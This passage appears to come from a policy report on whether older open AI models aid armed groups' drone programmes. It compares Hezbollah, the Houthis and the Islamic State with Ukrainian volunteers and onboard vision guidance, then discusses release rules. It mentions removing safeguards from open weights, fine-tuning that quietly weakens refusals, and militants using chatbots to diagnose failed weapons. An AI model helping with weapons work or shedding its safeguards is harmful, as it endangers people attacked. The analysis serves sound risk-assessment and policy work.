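| Practice | Large: many flights, with written reports | Large: more than a decade of war | Large: Syria, then 15 months of training |
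| Copying other wars | Little, as it was among the first | Not clear | Large: Russia and Ukraine |
| Software | Came with the drones | Probably came with supplied systems | Little known, since pilots steer by hand |
| AI | None shown, and before chatbots | Suspected in future drones, none shown | None shown |

Only civilian goods and practice contributed a lot in all three cases. A sponsor was very valuable to the Houthis, who attack distant ships and cities, but the Islamic State managed a short-range campaign without one. The loss of the Syrian route is a rough test of how much Hezbollah needed Iran's deliveries. Its drone attacks increased after the route closed, so goods bought on the market could evidently replace some of what Iran used to send, at least for close-range fighting, though they were a poor substitute for long-range missiles.

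Copying has become easier since the Islamic State's campaign. Combating Terrorism Center's *On the Horizon* argues that developments in the war in Ukraine are lowering the barriers for other groups to use drones at greater scale, speed and range. Thousands of videos from Ukraine had already shown that cheap FPV drones could threaten armoured vehicles, so Hezbollah did not have to discover this itself.

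The evidence against AI use is much stronger for the Islamic State than for Hezbollah. The Islamic State's drone campaign ended before chatbots existed, while Hezbollah's grew as they became common. For Hezbollah, the evidence is only that nobody has reported any AI, and most of the people who study its drones are outside observers. Israeli troops have captured some of the drones, so their army could probably tell whether a vision model was running on board, though it might not publish the answer. It could not tell from a captured drone whether someone had asked a chatbot why a motor kept failing. Such use can go unreported for years, as it did when Boko Haram's factions trained commanders to use chatbots for about three years before Juelich's study made it public.

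The Islamic State and Hezbollah adapted at a similar pace. About 30 months passed between the Islamic State's first known drone purchases and the peak of its bombing in spring 2017. Hezbollah took about 28 months to go from its first claimed attack with FPV drones to its heavy use of them in April 2026. If chatbots had greatly accelerated this kind of work, one might expect Hezbollah to have moved faster, especially with Ukraine's example to follow. The comparison is crude because the two groups faced different enemies and Hezbollah spent more than half of that time under a ceasefire. It is stronger evidence against a dramatic acceleration than against a modest one.

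### Room for AI to add something

These histories give the sceptics a good argument. The largest documented gains in armed groups' use of drones came from commercial purchases, foreign supply and practice, and at least one of the three programmes did not use a language model at all. AI should therefore not be the default explanation when a group with drones becomes more dangerous. The suggestion that JNIM's drones show the use of open models is an example of assuming AI is the cause.

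These cases also weaken the sceptics' argument that terrorists are cautious about new methods of attack, as Glazzard and colleagues describe them, though Byman and Subrahmanian give good reasons for such caution. The Islamic State went from its first drone killing to as many as 100 bombings a month in about half a year. Hezbollah was using an idea from Ukraine before the Israeli army had put the defence against it into practice. Groups like these adopt a technology quickly once it is cheap, works and suits a fight they are already in. Open models are already cheap, and privately run ones may eventually meet the other two conditions.

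AI could still help groups that have succeeded without it. How much it helps depends on what limits the group now. According to the Institute for the Study of War, Hezbollah is limited by few operators, slow target selection and poor coordination between drone teams and ground troops. A chatbot cannot give a pilot hours of practice, but it might help a commander's staff review failed attacks or organise several teams. Former Boko Haram members say they used chatbots for similar purposes. No published test has measured how well an open model performs these tasks for a drone force.

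Established drone programmes may be best placed to benefit from older open models, because they already have drones, pilots and somewhere to test ideas, and can quickly find out when a model's advice is wrong. They also attack often enough for a small improvement to matter. The 637 drone attacks that the Alma Center recorded come to about ten a day.

A group without a drone programme would need to buy drones, practise and probably lose many of them before a lack of tactical advice became its main problem. An older open model could answer a beginner's questions along the way, but so could the videos and manuals from Ukraine. The model would make the group more capable only if it helped more than the material already available, which has been improving since 2022.

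## What Ukrainian volunteers and small vision models show

Nobody has shown that AI helped Hezbollah, the Houthis or the Islamic State build up their drones. In Ukraine, AI guides some of both armies' small drones, and soldiers and officials have described how well it works. Ukrainian civilians have also assembled drones at home from parts bought online. Their experience shows what people with no background in arms production can do and how much help they needed.

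### From home workshops to mass production

Ukrainian forces had used civilian quadcopters since 2014, as Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues note in *Mapping the MilTech War* (2026). After Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, hobbyists began helping the army with its drones. Volunteers also taught troops to share a drone's video over an ordinary video-call service so others could watch the battlefield live, according to Euromaidan Press (2025).

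Three people founded SocialDrone, a network of home drone builders, in the summer of 2022, one of them told Michigan Public (2024). It began recruiting the public in 2023. The Washington Post's *As Ukraine runs low on ammo, civilians build troops DIY drones* (2024) reports that volunteers sent in five FPV drones at first, seven the next week, then 13, and by February 2024, 400 in a single week. By late April the network had received about 5,000 drones and sent 4,500 of them to the front.

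The builders included a florist and a 13-year-old who worked on drones at weekends. The florist had made 150 drones and raised more than $200,000 for parts, mostly through online donations. The builders followed published instructions and bought the parts from a Chinese shopping site. Wounded former soldiers helped test the drones in parks and fields around Kyiv. Soldiers added the explosives at the front, and the civilians never handled them.

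Before the network began building drones, one of its founders had set up a ten-day course for military pilots. The first graduates complained that they had returned to the front with new skills but no drones. Larger charities trained far more people, and Kostiuk and colleagues credit a few of them with giving technical training to hundreds of thousands of personnel. Soldiers often sent the builders photographs and sometimes footage of the drones in use.

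The state was paying for some of this by 2023. That August, the government's fundraising platform, a large charity and a bank launched a joint appeal that raised 235 million hryvnias for 10,000 FPV drones with ammunition. The drones had reached 53 units by December, according to UNITED24's *Our defenders have already received all 10,000 FPV drones* (2023). Ukrinform's *Ternopil community hands over more than 900 FPV drones to defenders* (2024) reports that the city of Ternopil bought more than 900 drones from its budget in 2024. The Kupiansk authorities paid part of the costs of people who built drones at home, according to Espreso.

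Ukraine also created a separate branch of its armed forces for drones, and a state agency called Brave1 now helps more than 2,000 private companies find grants, investors and military buyers. The military adopted volunteers' software too. Delta, the system Ukrainian forces use to see the battlefield and coordinate on it, began in 2016 as a digital map that volunteers drew for soldiers in the Donbas, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*.

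Factories soon produced far more drones than the volunteers. Ukrainian companies made over 2 million FPV drones in 2024, while SocialDrone had sent a total of about 0.2% of that number to the front by April of that year. *On Ukraine’s homefront, a DIY drone industry helps fill military’s needs* (The Christian Science Monitor, 2024) found that home builders still supplied many units at the end of the year. But their larger contribution was probably getting drones and trained pilots to units before the state could do so on a large scale.

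### What onboard vision does

An FPV pilot loses control of the drone if jamming, a hill or a building blocks the radio signal. For the last part of the flight, the pilot finds and selects a target, and a vision model on the drone tracks it in the camera's images. If the link fails, the drone can keep flying towards the target.

In November 2025 a Ukrainian pilot told Reuters that a recent strike on what looked like a Russian tank 20 kilometres away would have been impossible without this guidance. By then Ukraine had introduced dozens of such systems, some of which were installed in thousands of drones, and Russia was using the technology too. Ukraine says a human must make every decision to strike.

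The Institute for the Study of War (2025) explains that vision models are easier to put on drones when developers train them for specific, predictable tasks. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 CSIS report by Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government, says that Ukrainian engineers often take openly published vision software and retrain it on footage from the front instead of writing their own. Some of the technology is quite old. One American company's military recognition software grew out of a feature it first developed in 2014 to let consumer drones follow athletes.

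Vision guidance came too late to explain most of the effect drones have had in this war. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million drones it built that year. Kostiuk and colleagues report that drones caused under 10% of casualties in 2022 and more than 70% by 2025. Much of that rise must have come from mass-produced drones flown by hand.

### Where the 80% figure comes from

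According to Bondar's report, autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that hit their targets from around 10–20% to around 70–80%. This is the most quoted figure for the technology, and Breaking Defense (2025) repeated it as a "three- or four-fold" improvement on the day the report came out.

In July 2024, Max Makarchuk, who leads Brave1's work on AI, told Reuters that most FPV units hit with 30–50% of their drones and new pilots with as few as 10%. He predicted that AI-operated drones could reach about 80%. Eight months later, Bondar reported almost the same figure as already achieved. Her evidence was interviews in which people from several military organisations and companies agreed that the numbers were right. They knew the subject well, but the companies had products to sell, and nobody appears to have published a trial comparing guided and unguided drones under the same conditions.

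Bondar also counts a hit generously, as a strike within a "reasonable radius" of the target rather than on a particular point. Her starting figure of 10–20% describes ordinary missions with cheap drones. Elsewhere in the report, she says highly skilled operators succeed 30–50% of the time. If 75% of guided drones hit, the improvement depends heavily on who was flying before:

| Baseline | Hits without guidance | Hits with guidance, as a multiple |
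|---|---|---|
| New pilots (Makarchuk) | 10% | 7.5 times |
| Ordinary missions (Bondar) | 10–20% | 3.8 to 7.5 times |
| Highly skilled operators (Bondar) | 30–50% | 1.5 to 2.5 times |

An independent count gives some idea of how much guidance could add. Jakub Jajcay, a former Slovak officer, kept flight statistics while volunteering in a Ukrainian FPV team for six months in 2024 and 2025. *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (Jajcay, 2025) reports that in 43% of sorties, the drone hit the intended target and the explosive went off. Counting missions the team had to turn down because of weather, faults or interference, the figure was between 20% and 30%. Enemy jamming brought down the drone in 31% of sorties.

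Suppose that guidance had saved every drone lost to enemy jamming, and that those drones had then hit as often as the rest:

43 ÷ (100 − 31) = 62%

That would be a large improvement, but well short of 80%. Even if every jammed drone had hit, the total would have been 74%. Guidance might also have prevented some misses and some losses of signal near the ground, so the figure could be higher than 62%. Guidance would not have helped with dead batteries, explosives that failed to go off or the quarter of drones that could not take off. Jajcay's numbers come from one team in one sector, but he counted them himself and had no product to sell.

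### Reports from the front

Soldiers gave mixed accounts from the start. In March 2025, the commander of a National Guard drone unit said tests of the technology had produced uneven results, while developers were claiming hit rates of 80%, according to Euromaidan Press, citing *Forbes*. CEPA, a Washington think tank, quotes a warning that the software often fails in cluttered surroundings, where it can be confused by trees or mistake a shining puddle for a vehicle. Operators therefore have to check what it has selected.

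The clearest figures from outside a test range are for a drone made by the German company Helsing. According to a Ukrainian document described in Militarnyi's *WELT*, it hit its target in only five of 14 cases in Ukraine, and most of the misses were due to technical problems rather than Russian defences. It had earlier hit 17 times out of 17 in a German army trial, UNITED24 Media reports. It later hit 15 targets out of 17 in an exercise in Lithuania, according to razomua.media's *Helsing HX-2 struck 15 of 17 targets in Lithuania*.

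With only fourteen cases, the true rate in combat could be anywhere from about 13% to 65%. Still, the gap between 36% in combat and 94% in the other two settings combined is much too wide to be chance. It is less clear how much the vision model contributed to the gap. European Pravda's *Media* (2026), citing Bloomberg, says that some of the AI components were missing from the drones and that Ukraine had paused further orders after the tests. Helsing disputes the reports of poor performance, according to DW. The episode is evidence that trials at home overstate how well a weapon will work at the front. It is weaker evidence that vision guidance does not work.

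By the summer of 2026, AI guidance looked more useful. Axe (2026), in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, argues that Jajcay was right to be disillusioned at the time, but that AI guidance has since largely solved the jamming problem. It spread through short-range FPV drones in 2025 and reached longer-range drones in 2026, which from that spring were hitting Russian supply convoys far behind the front. An army at war would be unlikely to keep fitting the guidance to its drones if pilots found it useless, so its spread is good evidence that it helps, though not that it helps three- or fourfold.

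In June 2026, CSIS found that target recognition and help with navigation were routine in Ukraine, but that nobody had fielded a drone that could do the whole job alone. Hitting one target with one FPV drone still took three to six people.

### Why the lag of large models may be the wrong measure

The AI systems with the best record in combat are older, small vision models that run on drones. Whether Kimi K3 trails the best closed models by three months or three years makes no difference to what these vision models can do. By 2024, openly published vision software was good enough for Ukrainian engineers to build on, and restricting the next large language model would not remove anyone's access to it.

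This fits Fishman's view that a model well behind the frontier can be good enough for a violent purpose. It also supports the sceptics, because the Ukrainian case provides almost no evidence on whether an older chatbot makes a group more dangerous.

Language models could be useful for adapting published vision software to a particular drone. Fitting one Ukrainian system to a new type of drone takes several weeks to a month, even with help from the company that makes the system. A language model might do some of the programmers' work, as models did with mixed success in Anthropic's simulations. Broekaert and Clarke think "vibe-coding", or having a chatbot write software from a plain description, could help technically minded recruits adapt vision-based navigation for commercial drones. The lag of open language models would matter for this work, even though the finished drone would not carry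 a language model.

Drones can also avoid jamming without AI. A drone guided through a thin cable has no radio link to jam, and CEPA reported that cable-guided drones were dominating the battlefield while commanders waited for AI systems to improve. Hezbollah also chose cable-guided drones. For a group in its position, a vision model adds less capability because the alternative is a cable-guided drone rather than one that jamming can bring down. The cable can snag and makes the drone slower and harder to fly, so a group that could get both might still prefer vision for some attacks.

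### Which armed groups could do the same

Broekaert and Clarke expect some techniques from Ukraine, such as ways of flying small drones under heavy jamming, to spread to the Islamic State's branches in Somalia, the Sahel and Afghanistan. But they don't expect its cells to match the costly, integrated systems that Ukraine has fielded, including its AI-augmented drones. The advantages behind those systems are unevenly spread among armed groups:

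| What Ukrainian volunteers had | Clandestine cell | Insurgents holding territory |
|---|---|---|
| Legal supply and public fundraising | Small purchases at most, made in secret | Smugglers and front companies, which police can disrupt |
| Open workshops and test flights | Very little | Yes, though air strikes can destroy them |
| Constant reports from combat | Almost none | Yes, from their own attacks |
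| Combat footage for training models | None of their own | Some |
| A friendly state | No | Sometimes a sponsor |

A clandestine cell has the least to work with. SocialDrone could post its instructions publicly, ask strangers for money and fly in a public park every weekend, but any of these could get a cell's members arrested. The volunteers also left the most dangerous work to trained soldiers, whereas a cell would have to do it alone. A cell would have few drones to lose while learning, and the three to six people needed for each flight might be its entire membership.

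Such a cell might not need onboard vision. The guidance is mainly for defeating jamming, and a crowd in a street usually has no jammers nearby. A drone flown by hand would usually keep its link there, so the model would mainly make up for a lack of flying skill. Vision guidance is most useful against armies, which have jammers, and the groups that regularly fight armies are mostly insurgents.

Insurgents also have other resources that the Ukrainians had. The Islamic State collected written reports from its drone teams, and Hezbollah has workshops across Lebanon and pilots who fly against a modern army. But they still have far less combat footage. An American company is preparing half a million hours of drone video from Ukraine to train military AI (Hale, 2026, *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used*). The Alma Center counted 637 Hezbollah drone attacks in nine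 weeks. If each had produced half an hour of video, the total would be about 320 hours.

That comparison exaggerates the handicap, because the models are small and Ukrainian companies train them on small datasets, some of which come from public sources. A capable group could therefore build a first version. Keeping it useful is harder, because the enemy changes its camouflage and decoys, and Ukrainian engineers have to retrain their models repeatedly. They can do that because they receive new footage from the front every day and the army tells them what has stopped working.

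Autonomous guidance could also help an insurgency that is short of pilots, though it probably makes a mediocre pilot more effective without doing much for someone who can barely fly. Bondar reports that soldiers can learn to use the autonomous functions in anything from 30 minutes to a day. Someone still has to fly the drone to the area and find the target before the guidance takes over, and those skills take longer to learn. Jajcay says the standard course for Ukrainian drone pilots takes about five weeks and a highly proficient operator needs months. Kostiuk and colleagues conclude from Ukraine's experience that an army must train people early because training "cannot be shortened". This limits how much the guidance could help a group like Hezbollah, which has only about 100 qualified operators by the Israeli army's estimate.

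A state sponsor could spare a group most of these obstacles by supplying drones with the guidance already installed. Russia has the technology, and Iran has given its partners finished weapons for decades. Captured drones would be less useful, because Ukrainian developers encrypt their software to make it hard to copy. If vision guidance appears on an insurgent group's drones, investigators will need to find out whether the group built it or received it before treating it as evidence of what open models can do.

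## Whether expertise or materials hold armed groups back

Much of the disagreement about older open models is about what armed groups lack, because a language model can supply advice and code but not parts, money, a safe place to work or hands-on experience. A group has little need for an engineer if its sponsor delivers finished drones, and even a good engineer can't build drones without parts.

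### Manuals and practice

Brian Jackson and Michael Kenney have done much to explain why instructions alone are rarely enough. Jackson's *Technology Acquisition by Terrorist Groups* (2001) drew on research into how firms adopt new technology. *Aptitude for Destruction* (2005), a study he led at the American research organisation RAND, distinguished explicit from tacit knowledge. Explicit knowledge exists in a physical form, such as a manual, blueprint or device, and passes fairly easily between groups. Tacit knowledge is the skill, often intuitive, that an expert builds up over a career. Experts have trouble putting it into words, so a learner often has to meet one in person.

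The study's main example is the Provisional IRA's mortars. The group reportedly found plans in military reference books, but it still had to learn to make mortars that worked and to use them well. It learned much of this from its early failures. In the group's early years, its own bombs killed more of its members than the British Army did, though the number of members it lost per bombing later fell a good deal. Jemaah Islamiyah, a jihadist group in South-East Asia, set 38 bombs for Christmas Eve 2000, and almost half of them did not go off. Its later bombs were more reliable.

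Kenney (2010), in *Beyond the Internet*, disputed the common view that terrorists could train themselves online without camps or practice. Kenney used the Greek word techne for technical knowledge that can be written down as clear steps, and métis for the practical sense that people get only by doing something. *Organizational Learning and Islamic Militancy* (National Institute of Justice, 2010), which Kenney wrote after five months of fieldwork in Britain and Spain, contrasts two cells. Medical doctors carried out the failed car bombings in London and Glasgow in 2007. The London bombers of 2005, whose attacks left 56 people dead, were petty criminals. Two of them had trained in Pakistan, so the contrast is not purely one of schooling against practice, but it shows that general education is a poor substitute for technical knowledge or practical experience.

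Métis is also local. Two of the September 11 hijackers had fought in Bosnia and trained in Afghanistan, and al-Qaeda first intended them to be pilots. They struggled to learn English and even to rent a flat in California, and men who had lived in Germany for years took over the flying. A chatbot could help with translation and paperwork today, but learning to fly would be as hard as before.

Language models supply explicit knowledge. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, beginners with models outperformed even experts on computer-based work. The laboratory trial is consistent with Kenney's doubts about practical skill, but Kenney was writing about web pages, and users can ask a model why something went wrong.

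### The loss of engineers in Mosul

The Islamic State's vehicle bombs are the best-known case of an armed group running short of expertise. Suicide attacks make it hard for a group to learn, because the person with the most direct experience of each attack dies in it. *Under the Hood* (Tveteraas, 2024), which draws on interviews in Mosul and Baghdad and on the group's internal documents, finds that the group worked around this by keeping the same people in production, coordination and support for as long as it could. But it then lost a great deal whenever one of them died.

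By the spring of 2017, ISIS was losing many of its experts. Broekaert and Clarke report that its bombs became less lethal and more poorly made, and that staff turnover damaged the group's institutional memory. Major Kevin Ryan, the intelligence officer of an American brigade working with the Iraqi army, gave the same explanation during the battle for Mosul. "The biggest thing he's limited on right now are his experts," Ryan said of the enemy in Task & Purpose's *See The Suicide Tractors And DIY Rounds ISIS Lost In Mosul*. Those experts had died or fled, and Ryan also blamed their absence for the poor quality of the group's homemade ammunition.

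Michael Knights and Alexander Mello, writing for the Combating Terrorism Center in April 2017, put more weight on other causes. They studied the fighting in the eastern half of the city, which ended that January. The group had been launching about ten vehicle bombs a day there, and half of them hit. By early January it was launching one or two, and fewer than one in six got through. That is a fall from about five hits a day to about one every four days:

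10 × 0.5 = 5 hits a day, against 1.5 × 0.17 ≈ 0.25

Hits fell by a factor of about 20. The number of attacks fell nearly sevenfold and the share that hit fell threefold, so most of the decline came from fewer attacks. Air strikes had destroyed workshops and cut all five bridges over the Tigris, which ran between the factories in the west and the fighting in the east. Iraqi troops had also learned to block the roads. The bombs became cruder, but losing the workshops would have caused that even if the group's engineers were still alive. Haste may also have contributed, since the group used vehicle bombs at a faster pace as its hold on Mosul weakened, according to a 2018 article in Small Wars Journal.

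These accounts don't really conflict. Ryan spoke roughly four months later and was describing the western half of the city. By then, a shortage of engineers may well have limited the group more than a shortage of materials. But Ryan also said the group was losing stores of weapons as Iraqi forces advanced. The loss of engineers probably reduced the quality of the bombs, but nobody has separated its effect from the effects of losing workshops, roads and time.

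Losing an expert does not always do this much damage. When Gabriel Cleary, the Provisional IRA's director of engineering, went to prison for five years, the group went on introducing better mortars because other members knew enough to continue. But RAND describes an American engineer who was developing anti-aircraft missiles for the group. When the police arrested the engineer, the group lost the early results. A language model might help in a case like the engineer's by explaining the expert's notes to a successor, but it could not recover what nobody had written down.

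### Shortages that advice cannot fix

Anthropic expects access to materials and manufacturing equipment to remain an important constraint "for now", an admission that weakens the company's own warning.

For example, the Islamic State in Mosul had a shortage of drones that better advice would not have fixed. The group still had people who could fly them and had already worked out how to arm them. But according to Task & Purpose, the siege had cut its supply lines, so it could not replace the drones it lost.

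Territory also mattered. Mironova and Whiteside (2017) call control of territory the key driver of the Islamic State's dramatic increase in suicide bombing capacity. Rueben Dass, who studies how terrorist groups adopt drones, takes a similar view. His model, which Small Wars Journal summarises, includes technical capacity as one factor alongside leadership, outside support and what other groups have already tried. Dass stresses that larger funds pay for research and hardware, and that territory and access to commercial technology let a group experiment and expand.

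However, expertise and materials are partly interchangeable. The Provisional IRA could buy only a limited number of rocket-propelled grenades on the international market, so it learned to make its own. In Mosul, fighters who were running out of supplies turned to making ammunition from scrap. This takes more skill than firing factory-made rounds, and the people with that skill were dying, so the shortage of materials made the shortage of experts worse. A model that helped a group make do with ordinary goods would therefore also ease a shortage of materials, but only if the group could get those goods and had someone able to do the work.

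### An invented example with four stages

Suppose a project succeeds only if a group gets through four stages, with these invented chances of success: finding the people (0.9), getting the materials (0.5), solving a technical problem (0.3) and acting undetected (0.8). Multiplying them gives the chance that the whole project succeeds, about 0.11.

| Situation | Calculation | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
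| No model | 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.8 | 0.108 |
| A model doubles the chance of solving the technical problem | 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 | 0.216 |
| An older model raises that chance only to 0.4 | 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.8 | 0.144 |
| The group always finds the people it needs, with no model | 1.0 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.8 | 0.12 |
| Materials are very scarce, no model | 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.3 × 0.8 | 0.0108 |
| Materials are very scarce, and a model doubles the technical chance | 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.8 | 0.0216 |

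Help matters most at a stage where the group is likely to fail. Raising the success rate of recruitment from 90% to 100% adds only about one percentage point to the overall chance of success, while doubling the chance of technical success adds nearly eleven.

The last two rows show why people can look at the same model and disagree about it. Relative uplift is the new chance of success divided by the old one. Absolute uplift is the difference between them:

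relative uplift = new chance at the stage ÷ old chance at the stage

absolute uplift = increase at the stage × the chances at all the other stages

The model doubles the group's chance of success however scarce materials are, because the odds of passing the other stages are the same with or without it. But the increase in percentage points depends on those odds, and falls from 10.8 to about one when materials are scarce. The claims that a model doubles the danger and that it adds about one percentage point may therefore both be right.

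For most decisions the absolute figure is more useful, because it shows how many more attacks to expect. If 100 groups like the one with scarce materials each tried once, the model would add about one success, compared with about 11 if they had the better supply. The example also shows that a supplier can help a group much more than an adviser can. A sponsor that guaranteed materials to the group with scarce ones would raise its chance of success twentyfold, from 0.0108 to 0.216, without any model.

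### Stages that interact and groups that try again

The calculation treats the stages as separate, but work on one often affects another. Practice is the clearest example. According to the National Institute of Justice article, militants have to practise to become competent, but practising exposes them to the police. Some trainers let students fire a weapon or set off a bomb only on the last day, which is safer but teaches them less.

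In the invented example, suppose practice doubles the chance of technical success to 0.6, but the noise halves the chance of staying undetected to 0.4. The overall chance of success is then 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.4, which is still 0.108, so the group has gained nothing. If a model let the group reach the same skill with less practice, and the chance of staying undetected fell only to 0.6, the overall chance would be 0.162. Advice might therefore help a hidden group more than its effect on the technical stage suggests. It might also help less, if the group asks a hosted chatbot and the company reports the group.

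Mistakes at one stage can also affect others. A wrong answer can ruin a test and waste materials, or cause an accident that kills the only person who could have corrected it. The Provisional IRA's early record suggests that such losses do set groups back.

Groups also try more than once. If attempts are independent and each has a chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in ten is:

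1 − (1 − p)¹⁰

With the better supply of materials, the model raises a group's chance of at least one success in ten attempts from 68% to 91%. With scarce materials, it raises that chance from about 10% to 20%, a gain of nine points, even though it adds only one point on a single attempt. A small absolute uplift is therefore not reassuring when a group keeps trying.

But real attempts are seldom independent. If a blockade kept a group from getting materials in March, it will probably do the same in April, so ten attempts may be hardly better than one. A clandestine group may also be caught before it makes ten attempts. If it has a 0.8 chance of avoiding detection each time, it has only an 11% chance of completing all ten undetected. An insurgency in territory it controls can usually survive more failures.

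### Can a patient adviser replace practice?

Kenney and Jackson wrote before any software could discuss a failed test. RAND divides a group's learning into acquiring, interpreting, distributing and storing information. Manuals and the internet had already made information easier to acquire. A chatbot could also help interpret it, which takes background knowledge that a group without experts lacks. The cell in Yemen used Claude this way after its rocket failed, and former Boko Haram members described asking chatbots what had gone wrong.

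Good interpretation could shorten trial and error. In another invented case, a workshop needs 12 rounds of testing. Each round takes ten days to build and test something and four days to work out what went wrong:

| | Rounds | Days per round | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 12 | 10 + 4 | 168 days |
| The model explains each failure in a day | 12 | 10 + 1 | 132 days |
| It also cuts the number of rounds to eight | 8 | 10 + 1 | 88 days |

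Faster explanations alone save about a fifth of the time. Needing fewer rounds saves more, and would also save materials and reduce the risk of discovery. That larger saving depends on the explanations being right, and a beginner may leave out an important detail because they don't know it matters, whereas an experienced trainer standing beside them would see it.

The evidence so far suggests that a model can replace a little practice. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* estimated an 81% to 96% probability that models helped people progress further through the steps of a task, though the benefit was modest.

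Researchers running a trial with harmless practical tasks could test this better by counting the attempts and spare parts each person used before succeeding. If people with a model needed far fewer attempts than people with only a manual, the model would be replacing some of the practice. The researchers should then take the model away and set a similar task. People who still did well would have learned the skill. Those who did worse would have been relying on the model, and an armed group in their position would lose the capability if it lost the laptop running the model.

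Armed groups' own records could show the same thing. The Provisional IRA's falling losses per bombing roughly measure how fast it learned, and captured documents might allow a similar count of failed tests for a group with chatbots. Records from a group that had lost its chief engineer would be especially useful. If its weapons stayed as good and the records showed that the engineer's successors relied on a model, that would be strong evidence for the argument about scarce skill. If quality fell as it did in Mosul, even though supplies remained steady, that would show the model had not replaced the engineers.

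### Which groups stand to gain most

The groups that could gain the most from an older open model have people, money, parts and somewhere safe to test its advice, but few specialists. Most of them will be insurgents who hold territory and can buy civilian goods. A group that has recently lost its engineers but kept its workshops could also gain a lot, at least until it trains new ones. Groups gain less if a sponsor already sends them trainers or finished weapons.

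Clandestine cells are harder to classify. They have few experts to ask, so a model could multiply their chance of solving a technical problem. But materials, secrecy and lack of practice usually keep their overall chance of success low, and doubling a low chance adds little. A cell with a reliable supplier could gain more. Lone attackers who use a knife, a car or a gun face hardly any technical problem. If they already had a 95% chance of solving it, even a perfect adviser could raise their overall chance of success by only about a twentieth.

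## What the views imply for releasing models and for defence

Rules on releasing new models cannot affect the open models that people have already downloaded. A law passed this month could at best change which older open models armed groups will have in 2027 and later. Governments worried about today's older models have to rely on defences, controls on parts and help from the companies that host models.

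The debate has produced three broad responses. Developers could test models before publishing their weights. Governments could use the time before open models catch up with closed ones to strengthen defences, or they could leave open release alone and spend the money on ordinary counterterrorism. A government could do some of each, but the responses rest on different assumptions about how much the models help armed groups.

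### Testing before publication

Adam Hadley wants developers to test for terrorist misuse on its own, instead of assuming that reviews of cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction cover it. Terrorism specialists would design the tests and publish the results. The tests would score whether a model complies separately from how useful its answers are. Hadley thinks countries should agree on such tests within months. He knew of no major open release whose developer had published an attempt to remove the model's safeguards. OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss came close, but it covered only biology and cybersecurity.

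This response assumes that a test can identify a dangerous model in advance and that a bad result would change the developer's decision. Neither assumption is certain to hold for military help. Existing benchmarks grade a model's answers, and nobody has run a trial that connects those grades to what people can do with the model's help. A test result can also go out of date, because someone may later find a way to make a published model more capable.

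The largest unsolved problem is how to make safeguards survive changes to the model. Hadley would like developers to build refusal so deeply into a model that removing it would ruin the abilities that make the model useful. No open-weight developer has publicly and convincingly shown that this works. Anthropic considers research on the safety of open models urgent. Users can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards when they train it further, and Özcan and colleagues report that standard tests often miss the change.

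Conventional weapons may be an especially hard case because code that steadies a delivery drone in the wind can also steady an attack drone. A model that couldn't help with attack drones would probably be worse at helping with delivery drones. Anthropic has this problem with its closed models too, and expects its new filters for weapons work to be imperfect because the engineering has so many civilian uses.

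Hadley would also place duties on companies that distribute or host models. A host could check customers who make large-scale use of models without safeguards. This would help most with the biggest open models, which few groups could run on their own equipment. It would not affect models run on private computers, and hosts in countries with lax rules could ignore the duty.

Özcan and colleagues propose a tiered system in which developers release a model more openly the more convincingly they have shown that it is safe. Critics fear that such conditions could amount to a ban. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, accuses Anthropic of opposing a ban while wanting to forbid everything that makes open models good. Whether a testing rule deserves that criticism depends on its threshold. A rule that blocked only models that failed a worst-case test might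 still allow most open releases, but nobody appears to have proposed a threshold based on measured uplift for conventional attacks.

### Adaptation buffers

In 2025, Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, argued for preparation in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She agrees that advanced AI could help terrorists carry out very harmful attacks, but disagrees that governments must therefore indefinitely prevent such models from spreading.

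Toner distinguishes between limiting who can train the most capable model and limiting who can reach a fixed level of capability. Training the most capable model takes an enormous computing cluster, which a government can find and watch. But reaching a fixed level of capability, such as the ability to help a beginner attack a power grid, keeps getting cheaper. Toner writes that a task can go from needing a world-class cluster to running on a high-end gaming chip in a couple of years. To keep that capability from terrorists, a government would have to monitor more and more people, with less and less success. She compares this to a world where a nuclear weapon needed less uranium every year, until the traces in a large plot of land were enough.

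Toner calls the time between when developers can clearly see that a capability is coming and when it is widely available an "adaptation buffer". Governments can lengthen it by delaying open releases or by forecasting new capabilities sooner. They should use it to build defences, many of which need not involve AI. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) had already urged more attention to adaptation alongside limits on what AI systems can do.

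Toner's examples come from cybersecurity and biology, but her argument also applies to armed groups, because most of what they want to do requires only a fixed level of capability. Software that can hit a parked vehicle stays useful to them even if better software appears.

Some of these buffers have already run out. Small vision models that can guide a drone have been openly available for years, and by early 2026 a model running on one good computer could probably match the chatbots that Boko Haram used in 2024. Time remains for the tasks that Kimi K3 failed in Anthropic's tests, such as hitting a moving vehicle. It is unclear how much, because nobody has published results on those tasks for the open models released since.

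### Is a lag of months long enough?

The time defenders have depends on more than the lag. An armed group needs time to put a new open model to use, which helps the defenders, but they lose any time that passes before they learn what closed models can do:

time to prepare = lag + time the group needs − delay before defenders know

Anthropic's drone tests show how large the delay can be. The company announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 but did not publish the model's drone results until 10 September, about five months later. It may have told governments earlier. The table uses that delay, the recent range of four to eight months for the lag, and invented figures for how quickly two groups adopt a model:

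| Situation | Calculation in months | Time to prepare |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled cell, short lag | 4 + 1 − 5 | None |
| Skilled cell, long lag | 8 + 1 − 5 | 4 months |
| Slow insurgency, short lag | 4 + 12 − 5 | 11 months |
| Slow insurgency, long lag | 8 + 12 − 5 | 15 months |
| Skilled cell, short lag, defenders told after one month | 4 + 1 − 1 | 4 months |

Warning defenders four months sooner helps exactly as much as lengthening the lag by four months, and is probably easier. Developers could do this by giving governments their test results when they finish the tests.

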